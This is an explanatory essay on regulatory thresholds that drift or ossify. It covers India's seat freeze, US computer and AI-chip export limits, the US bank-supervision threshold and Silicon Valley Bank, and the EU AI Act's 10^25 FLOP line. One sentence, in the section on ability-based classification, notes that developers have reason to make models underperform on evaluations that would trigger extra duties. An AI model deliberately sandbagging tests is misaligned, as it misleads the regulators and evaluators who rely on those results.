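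India's dated freeze is a compromise that protects the states that would lose seats and promises the others an eventual update, which they have not yet received. Parliament extended the freeze when it was due to end in 2001 and has now voted to extend it again. The deadline did force a negotiation in 2026, since doing nothing would have ended the freeze. But each extension increases the size of the correction and the number of politicians who could lose from it. If the new end date holds, the population shares in use will be 80 years old when the freeze ends.

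Courts can break a deadlock that legislators do not want to break, but only if they have a standard to apply and the power to enforce it. The European Court of Human Rights had a standard in Bosnia but could not rewrite the constitution. Indian judges would have trouble even finding a standard, because the freeze is part of the constitution. Countries that want a larger share of the seats in an international organisation usually have no court to go to.

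India could have avoided much of the problem by redistributing seats in steps. If parliament had closed a third of the gap after each census from 2001, Kerala would have lost a seat or two at a time and could have planned for it. The same approach could work with the 2027 figures, but the new amendment rules it out for another 25 years.

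## Computer exports and large banks: two older regulatory thresholds

The United States had trouble keeping two older thresholds current, even though the officials who set them, unlike legislators who redistribute seats, were not voting on their own jobs. It repeatedly raised its limit on the speed of exported computers in the 1990s and 2000s, but computers improved faster. It left the size at which banks face stricter supervision unchanged for eight years, then multiplied it by five after lobbying by banks that would benefit.

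### A speed limit for exported computers

In the 1990s the United States rated computers in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export the fastest ones. Officials worried that foreign governments would use them to design weapons or break codes. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, reports a limit of 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

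In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy any machine, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the later disputes were about Tier 3, about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters to Tier 3 needed a licence for machines above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if civilian.

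Exporters had to work out for themselves which kind of buyer they had. In 1997 several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office). Congress responded that November in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object, and if they did, the company needed a licence.

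The president could raise the notice level without Congress's approval, but only after sending it a report and waiting 180 days. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code required the report to cover whether other countries sold similar machines, every potential military use of machines at the new level, and the effect on national security. The president could raise the civilian licence limit immediately, so exporters had two numbers to follow.

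The dates below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, White House statements and the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Notice level took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | None | – |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 | With the new law |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
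| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about six years, which means that it doubled roughly every fifteen months.

### Ordinary machines overtake the limit

The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (July 1999) predicted that single chips would pass 2,000 MTOPS within months, and that companies would soon be selling tens of thousands of systems that had counted as high-performance computers in 1995. The White House judged that machines up to 6,500 MTOPS were too common to control. Exporters still had to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS for another six months because of the waiting period.

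The administration wanted limits that would remain effective for at least six months. The waiting period was just as long, so a new notice level could be out of date by the time it took effect. In August 2000, the White House announced a level of 28,000 MTOPS before the 12,500 it had chosen in February was in force, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The computer industry's trade association, CCIA (2000), called the focus on MTOPS "pointless" and asked Congress to scrap or drastically shorten the waiting period. Congress cut it to 60 days that October.

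The law also required officials to check every covered computer after delivery. Tier 3 countries received 390 of them in the first reporting year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999). By January 2002, the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, and some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

A shorter wait could not stop buyers from linking many ordinary computers into a cluster, which was the larger problem. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. One research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, already had a cluster. The GAO called the export controls ineffective and MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure.

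The controls may still have slowed some buyers down. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to do much of the work by hand. But the limit could not stop a determined government from getting that much computing power.

### What the number stood for

The GAO also criticized six presidential reports justifying higher limits, starting with the July 1999 report. These presidential reports focused on how easily other countries could get fast computers and never fully assessed what a foreign military could do with machines at the new level, although the law required it. The GAO's criticism appears in *Export Controls* (1999), *Export Controls* (2001), *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

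There may have been no good way to make that assessment. The White House said in 1999 that the national security agencies had found no definitive line between computing speeds that were militarily useful and those that weren't. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS computer, and that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules. In practice the limit mostly reflected how common machines were, and officials raised it when a machine became too common to control.

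By January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration wanted to drop most of the controls. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that there was no effective way to control computer hardware. But the 1998 law required the administration to keep using MTOPS, so it raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and asked Congress to repeal the relevant provisions.

The limit came close to ossifying. The GAO and two expert panels also wanted to abandon MTOPS, but the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. Supporters of the limit argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that officials could keep adjusting it. The industry's warnings about lost sales were also questionable, since China bought only about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

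### A new unit in 2006

The government replaced the measure in April 2006, after the forty countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, had agreed on a new formula. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explains the change. The old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips performed in bulk for sound and video, which could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, specialised systems that apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

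The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to vector processors:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second

The export-control formula multiplies a computer's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Officials set the limit at a weighted speed of 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. In choosing this limit, they took account of clusters China already had. About twenty of the fast processors that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007 would reach it, so further increases were bound to follow.

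The numbers that depended on the main limit were not always updated when it changed. The Bureau admitted that a 500-MTOPS figure in its rules on licence reviews had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose several times.

McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought Congress might need to approve the new unit, because the 1998 law specified MTOPS. Instead, the president sent Congress a report, and the government changed the unit without amending the law. Ten years later, the law still required a report to Congress before a rule could raise the limit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) shows. The U.S. Code still lists the original 2,000 MTOPS, a tiny fraction of the speed of a modern phone.

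### AI chips built to fit under the line

In October 2022 the Bureau introduced new limits to keep advanced AI chips out of China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could exchange exactly 600 gigabytes per second and perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

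A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a connection speed of 400. It then made a similar version of its faster H100. Nvidia could legally sell these chips without a licence because only chips that met both conditions needed one.

The Bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023. It kept the 4,800 threshold, added a lower band starting at 2,400, and covered some weaker chips if they had high processing power for their area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the lower band.

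The revised rule also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which scored about 5,300. Like the desktop computers of 1999, the card was a consumer product that had reached a level regulators associated with much more specialised equipment. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

The chip limits did have an effect. The H20's score was only about 15% of the H100's, so it was much worse for training large models. But companies can design around any threshold that leaves out something useful, and this score left out memory. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model.

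The government then changed course several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all, and in July it said it would grant licences. In January 2026 it began considering sales to China case by case for chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, with a separate limit on memory speed. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market. Technological progress had not made the change necessary, because China still could not easily get equivalent chips elsewhere.

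### The AI Diffusion Framework and the rule of November 2026

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models. It capped the total processing power that most countries could each import at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. It also required a licence to export the *weights*, or trained parameters, of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that American domestic AI law also uses.

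The weights rule did not apply to models whose developers had published the weights. It also exempted any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one, so it would have loosened as published models improved. The second exemption was sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

Companies were due to comply with the framework from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that industry and American allies had protested against it, and that after the announcement companies were unsure which parts remained valid, because some parts repeated earlier guidance. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry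 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it.

That rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added another threshold. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries without importing them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as closing this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million points of total processing score. Recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

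An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. As chips improve, it will take fewer of them to reach the threshold, though the computing power it represents will stay the same.

The threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, so a company can't stay below it by spreading its chips over several connected sites. The MTOPS limits had no such protection against clusters. However, regulators now have to find out who is using the chips and how sites are connected, which is harder than reading a machine's specifications. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites before the consultation closes in January 2027.

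The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### The $50 billion line for banks

A bank's total assets are much easier to measure than a computer's power, and new technology doesn't make them obsolete as a measure. The American threshold for stricter bank supervision changed for political reasons.

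After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to take regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of withdrawals, and plan for their own orderly closure. Congress did not index the $50 billion to inflation or to the size of the economy.

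The case for a higher threshold was respectable. Many banks just above $50 billion took deposits and made ordinary loans, unlike the Wall Street firms at the centre of the crisis. Compliance was expensive, so a bank approaching the threshold had a reason to stop growing or to merge with a rival to spread the cost. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of regulation, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be better. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators for whom the act is named, also came to think that $50 billion was too low. From 2015 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit from a higher threshold.

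Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $40 billion in assets in 2015. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate that year to raise the threshold, arguing that banks of its size did not pose systemic risks. Other regional banks and their trade associations lobbied for the same change.

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for stricter regulation to $250 billion. The Senate passed the law by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets no longer faced the stricter standards. The Federal Reserve could still apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw a need. In 2019 it used this discretion to write lighter rules for most banks in that range, including a stress test every two years instead of every year.

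Inflation explains very little of the increase. Adjusted for consumer prices, $50 billion in July 2010 was worth about $58 billion in May 2018. Even a threshold tied to the size of the economy would have been below $70 billion. The rest of the increase came from a decision that mid-size banks needed less supervision.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank passed $50 billion in assets in 2017. It then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, unrecognised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital.

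About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and said it needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after that, when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed two days later. Becker had told the Senate that banks like his did not pose a risk to the financial system, but the government cited such a risk when it guaranteed all deposits at both banks.

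The Federal Reserve published a review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its head of supervision. The Fed blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control basic risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and to act on the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

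The review also criticised the weaker rules that followed the 2018 law. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement, and its easily sold assets would have fallen about 9% short of it in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would also have faced stress tests before 2024, when its first was due under the 2019 rules. The review added that a change in the Federal Reserve's approach to supervision had made staff less willing to press banks.

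Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the older rules would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's main stress test scenario for 2022 assumed a recession with very low interest rates, so it would have missed the danger of rising rates. The liquidity rule assumed that ordinary companies would withdraw at most 40% of their uninsured deposits over thirty days, but the bank's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of all deposits in two days. Supervisors also knew about many of the problems and had the power to act under any version of the rules. In a separate review, the GAO also found that supervisors had failed to escalate their concerns quickly enough.

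This reply is convincing about the final two days, because no liquidity rule then in use would have covered withdrawals on that scale. It is weaker about the preceding years. Under the stricter rules, the bank would have had to report a shortfall and fix it, which might have forced it to change course before its customers panicked. The higher threshold made the failure somewhat more likely, but poor management and timid supervision contributed more.

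The threshold also proved hard to lower after the failure. In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned against the plan, and by September 2024 Barr had agreed to drop most of it for banks with less than $250 billion. He wanted to keep a requirement to count losses on certain bonds, the part most relevant to Silicon Valley Bank.

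### Indexing the smaller lines

Regulators have since started to index some of the thresholds they control. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, raised several size thresholds in its own rules. Those rules now require an independent annual audit only for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million. From 2026 the thresholds also rise automatically with consumer prices, normally every two years. Like the American formula for seats in Congress, these increases need no further vote. But regulators can't index the $250 billion threshold this way, because Congress wrote it into law.

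Adjusting a threshold automatically for inflation gives banks less reason to lobby for a large correction every decade. It would also have left Silicon Valley Bank well above the threshold, since the $50 billion set in 2010 would have risen to only about $69 billion by the time the bank failed. Some recent proposals would raise thresholds by much more than inflation. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its own stricter risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Inflation since it set that threshold in 2014 would have justified raising it to less than $70 billion.

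## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI regulator has more freedom to change a threshold than American bank supervisors do. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that number without new legislation. The number has not changed since the Act entered into force in August 2024, though far more models now exceed it.

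### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

The Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. All providers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must document how their models work. Providers of *models with systemic risk*, a smaller class, have more duties. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

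The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the Act also uses a fixed threshold, presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the standard. At the end of 2023, only four well-known models had passed the threshold, so almost any model above it was among the most advanced. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP is now far behind the leaders, but the Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

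The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour (adversarial testing). The provider must also assess and reduce the risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. Publishing a model's weights exempts a provider from some of the ordinary documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

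Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they define their own risk tiers. Meeting formal technical standards would put them in a stronger legal position, because the Act presumes that providers who do so comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

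The Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the line

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as a model with systemic risk.

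This right is hard to use early. Erben and colleagues think a provider knows it will pass the threshold once it has committed the hardware, up to two weeks before the main training run. Nobody can test the model yet at that point, so the provider can only compare the model's design with those of existing models.

The Commission can also designate a model at or below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, test results and number of users. The Act sets another fixed number for one of these criteria, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

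The threshold therefore mainly determines who must justify changing a model's classification. The provider of a model above the threshold must persuade the Commission that the model is safe enough to leave the class, while the Commission must collect the evidence for bringing in a model below it. If the Commission raises the threshold, it must identify any dangerous model that falls between the old threshold and the new one.

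### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold by *delegated act*, a measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates the steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states.
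2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The new number takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Parliament needs an absolute majority to object, or 361 of its 720 members. The Council needs a qualified majority, or at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In Lebanon and Bosnia, by contrast, one community's representatives can stop an update by withholding their agreement.

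However, the existing threshold applies until the Commission amends it. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to do so "when necessary" but sets no deadline and no test of necessity. Without a deadline, the duty is hard to enforce. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the legislation in that case had set a deadline.

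Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold in response to developments such as better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. It also requires the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", which is a reason to raise it. The Commission therefore has legal grounds to move the threshold in either direction, and the Act doesn't specify which reason takes priority.

The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. Dropping compute altogether would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. It is unclear whether the Commission's power to amend a threshold would let it replace a number with a formula.

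The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

### How many models will pass the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They estimate how much computing power will be available and then divide it among models:

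1. The computing power used for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of past growth in Epoch AI's database (6.3-fold) and another forecaster's estimate (3.4-fold), which gets three times the weight.
2. Developers spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. The largest model each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training total.
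4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of the training total, and models in the next tenfold band take about 9%. This follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The simulation adds models to each band at random until it has used up that band's share.

Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median results and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of results.

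| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

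Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to the years 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts were within the predicted ranges. This is a weak test, because they had built the simulation using data from the same years.

Epoch AI's later count is a better check. Its total of 33 models by about mid-2025 is almost exactly halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Adding the 22 uncertain cases gives 55, already more than the median forecast for the end of 2025, so the total depends heavily on whether those cases are counted.

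Both figures may differ from the number of models that the Act covers. Some models on the list are available only outside the EU, and image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, and the forecast leaves out unreleased models and versions that other companies have modified. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may still come under the Act. An official count depends on the Commission, which must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date.

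Erben and colleagues' own forecast for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is clearly rising, but nobody can predict with much precision how many there will be in two years.

Even the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, 77 models above the threshold, would stretch the regulator. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, which would mean about two models per person. The July amendment also gave the office more work, including sole responsibility for most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no figure.

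### Would a relative threshold work better?

Kumar and Manning also looked at a relative threshold. For example, a regulator could set it at the start of each quarter to one tenth of the largest existing model's training compute, so developers would know the number for the next three months. The last column of the table shows how many new models this would cover each year, with medians of 14 to 16 from 2025 onwards.

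Comparing 165 models with 15 is misleading because the first number is a running total and the second covers a single year. The medians imply about 48 new models above the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2028 (165 minus 117), roughly three times as many as the relative threshold would capture that year.

The number of models that a relative threshold captures also varies more from year to year than the forecast suggests. Between 2020 and 2023, between 7 and 19 models a year were within a factor of ten of the largest. For 2024 the median estimate was 31, because the largest model in the database that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was slightly smaller than Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023. When the largest models stop growing for a year, more competitors come within range, and the regulator's workload increases.

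A relative threshold is better than a fixed one if the danger comes mainly from new abilities that nobody has yet learned to handle, and it would also suit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after larger models appear, and by then a relative threshold would exclude new models of its size.

### The advice to move to 10^26

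Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it covers only the most advanced models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study, but the views in it are their own and not the Commission's.

The forecasts suggest that raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help for about two years. The median estimate is that 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, nearly the same as the 23 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. By the end of 2028 the estimate is 81, compared with 77 above the present threshold at the end of 2026. A single increase would only postpone the problem, so Erben and colleagues also want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much new models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Training compute is growing four- to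 five-fold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months must allow for the compute used to train the largest models to double.

The three ways of updating that Erben and colleagues compare have different weaknesses, and companies could exploit each of them.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the largest known training run | No new decision needed | Takes no account of more efficient training | Reveal or hide a large run |
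| Review on fixed dates | Time to consult and gather evidence | May be too slow after a breakthrough | Time its releases and disclosures around the review |
| Continuous assessment by an expert body | Can respond quickly | Needs many experts and makes planning harder for developers | Disclose an ability that it never releases |

For example, a company could reveal a large experimental run just before a review in the hope that regulators raise the threshold above its next model. A company that wants its smaller competitors to remain regulated could keep such a run secret until the review is over.

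Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs. They also want regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that a company doesn't find halfway through a training run that the rules have changed. These measures would make planning easier, but the Commission could guard against timed disclosures better if it had its own information. It could check a company's figures against its electricity use or cloud providers' records, though Erben and colleagues doubt that it has the legal authority to demand such records.

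Twice-yearly reviews would also fit badly with the objection period, which can last up to six months. If Parliament or the Council used all of it, the Commission would be finishing its next review as the previous threshold took effect. The same thing happened with US limits on computer exports in 2000, when the White House announced a new limit before the last one was in force.

### Where training compute misses the risk

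A compute threshold works as long as more training reliably produces a more capable model. Erben and colleagues find that this link has weakened. One reason is *reasoning at run time*. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power. The threshold doesn't count this computing because it happens after training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how long their users let them run.

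Developers can also improve an existing model with further training that uses relatively little compute. If they stopped building larger models and only refined old ones this way, abilities would keep rising while training compute barely changed. Erben and colleagues think this would make compute thresholds useless for preventing harm, but they saw no sign of developers making this shift. Epoch AI's figures, which show training compute still growing, support that observation so far.

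*Distillation* causes a different problem. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce text or answers, then trains a smaller model, the student, on them. Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, producing those tokens takes another 10^25 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The student therefore exceeds the threshold only if the teacher's compute is counted too.

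The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, include the production of synthetic data in the total, so this student would be covered. But the Commission would have trouble checking the figure if the developer had rented the teacher from another company, because the developer would not know how much computing the teacher had used.

The study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre commissioned. Others cover classifying models by their abilities or by their *reach*, meaning how widely people use them. Test results are closer to what the Act is meant to regulate, but developers have a reason to make their models underperform on tests where a high score would bring extra duties. Reach is easy to count after release and matters for harms that grow with the number of users, such as a fault that affects thousands of businesses at once. It is a poor measure of the risk from a model that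 one malicious user could turn into a weapon.

Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model exists. The Act allows the Commission to use compute as a first filter and then designate other models based on their abilities or reach. The design is sensible, but it depends on the Commission having enough staff to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

### Pressure to raise the number

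Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. A few weeks earlier, France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold.

Companies just behind the frontier would gain the most from a higher threshold. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, the leading American developers would still exceed it with their best models and would avoid duties only for their smaller ones. A company whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would avoid those duties altogether. Kumar and Manning name the French developer Mistral among the newcomers that have begun to train models at the frontier.

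The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gave supporters of a higher threshold another argument. The independent experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would provide models with systemic risk. This is consistent with the forecasts, because one provider can have many models. Fifteen companies with five models each would have 75, about the number that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2026. But if many smaller companies pass the threshold, they will have to follow procedures that the chairs designed for a few very large ones.

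By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. Parliament and the Council could also have made one, because they were already amending the Act through another law, the Digital Omnibus. The European Union adopted that law on 8 July 2026. It made 43 numbered changes to the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the threshold or the duties attached to it.

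The threshold was still 10^25 in Osborne Clarke's text of 30 July 2026, and there is no sign that the Commission has since proposed or adopted a delegated act to change it. If the Commission adopted one in December 2026, the new threshold would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

The EU's threshold has drifted because the Commission has not used its power to change it. It has not ossified, since the Commission still has that power and nobody has blocked an attempt to use it. Waiting is the easiest course politically, because safety advocates would criticise an increase as deregulation and companies would oppose a cut. The outdated number also causes the Commission little trouble, because the AI Office can concentrate on the most advanced models and leave the others mostly alone. It is a bigger problem for smaller providers, who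 can't know when the office will start scrutinising them.

### The case for leaving the number low

Training has become more efficient, so a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold is more capable now than in 2024. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in mid-2026 is about as capable as one trained two years earlier with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption from models more capable than any on the market when the Act took effect, even if efficiency had only doubled each year.

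The duties are also affordable for most companies that can train such models. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs roughly $14 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. A university laboratory is unlikely to pass the threshold by accident. The argument will weaken as chips get cheaper, and it applies less well to a company that spends nearly all its money on one training run.

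Models with published weights are another reason for caution about raising the threshold. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't recall it, and anyone with modest resources can remove its safeguards. At present the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to assess the risks even if it gives the model away. If the threshold were 10^26, the Commission would first have to designate any model below that level, which it might not do until after the release.

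A low threshold also helps the Commission track how quickly developers are catching up with the frontier, because providers have to notify it of every model above 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold rose, the Commission could still request documents about models below it, but it would have to know which ones to ask about.

Erben and colleagues' concern about a shortage of staff is a good reply to much of this. Their argument is strongest against lowering the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, because that would bring in hundreds of older models. It is weaker against keeping the threshold where it is, because the AI Office can already choose which models to examine closely.

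The EU could keep 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for notification and a basic risk assessment, and require full evaluation and the other more expensive duties only for models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Smaller providers would then have less to do, and the Commission would still learn about their models. But the Commission could not make this change by delegated act, because the Act attaches all the extra duties to a single class of models.

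## Compute and revenue thresholds in American AI law

American AI laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The number first appeared in an executive order in October 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since written it into statutes. All three states combine it with a revenue threshold of $500 million a year and apply most duties only to companies above both. In each state, only the legislature can change either number.

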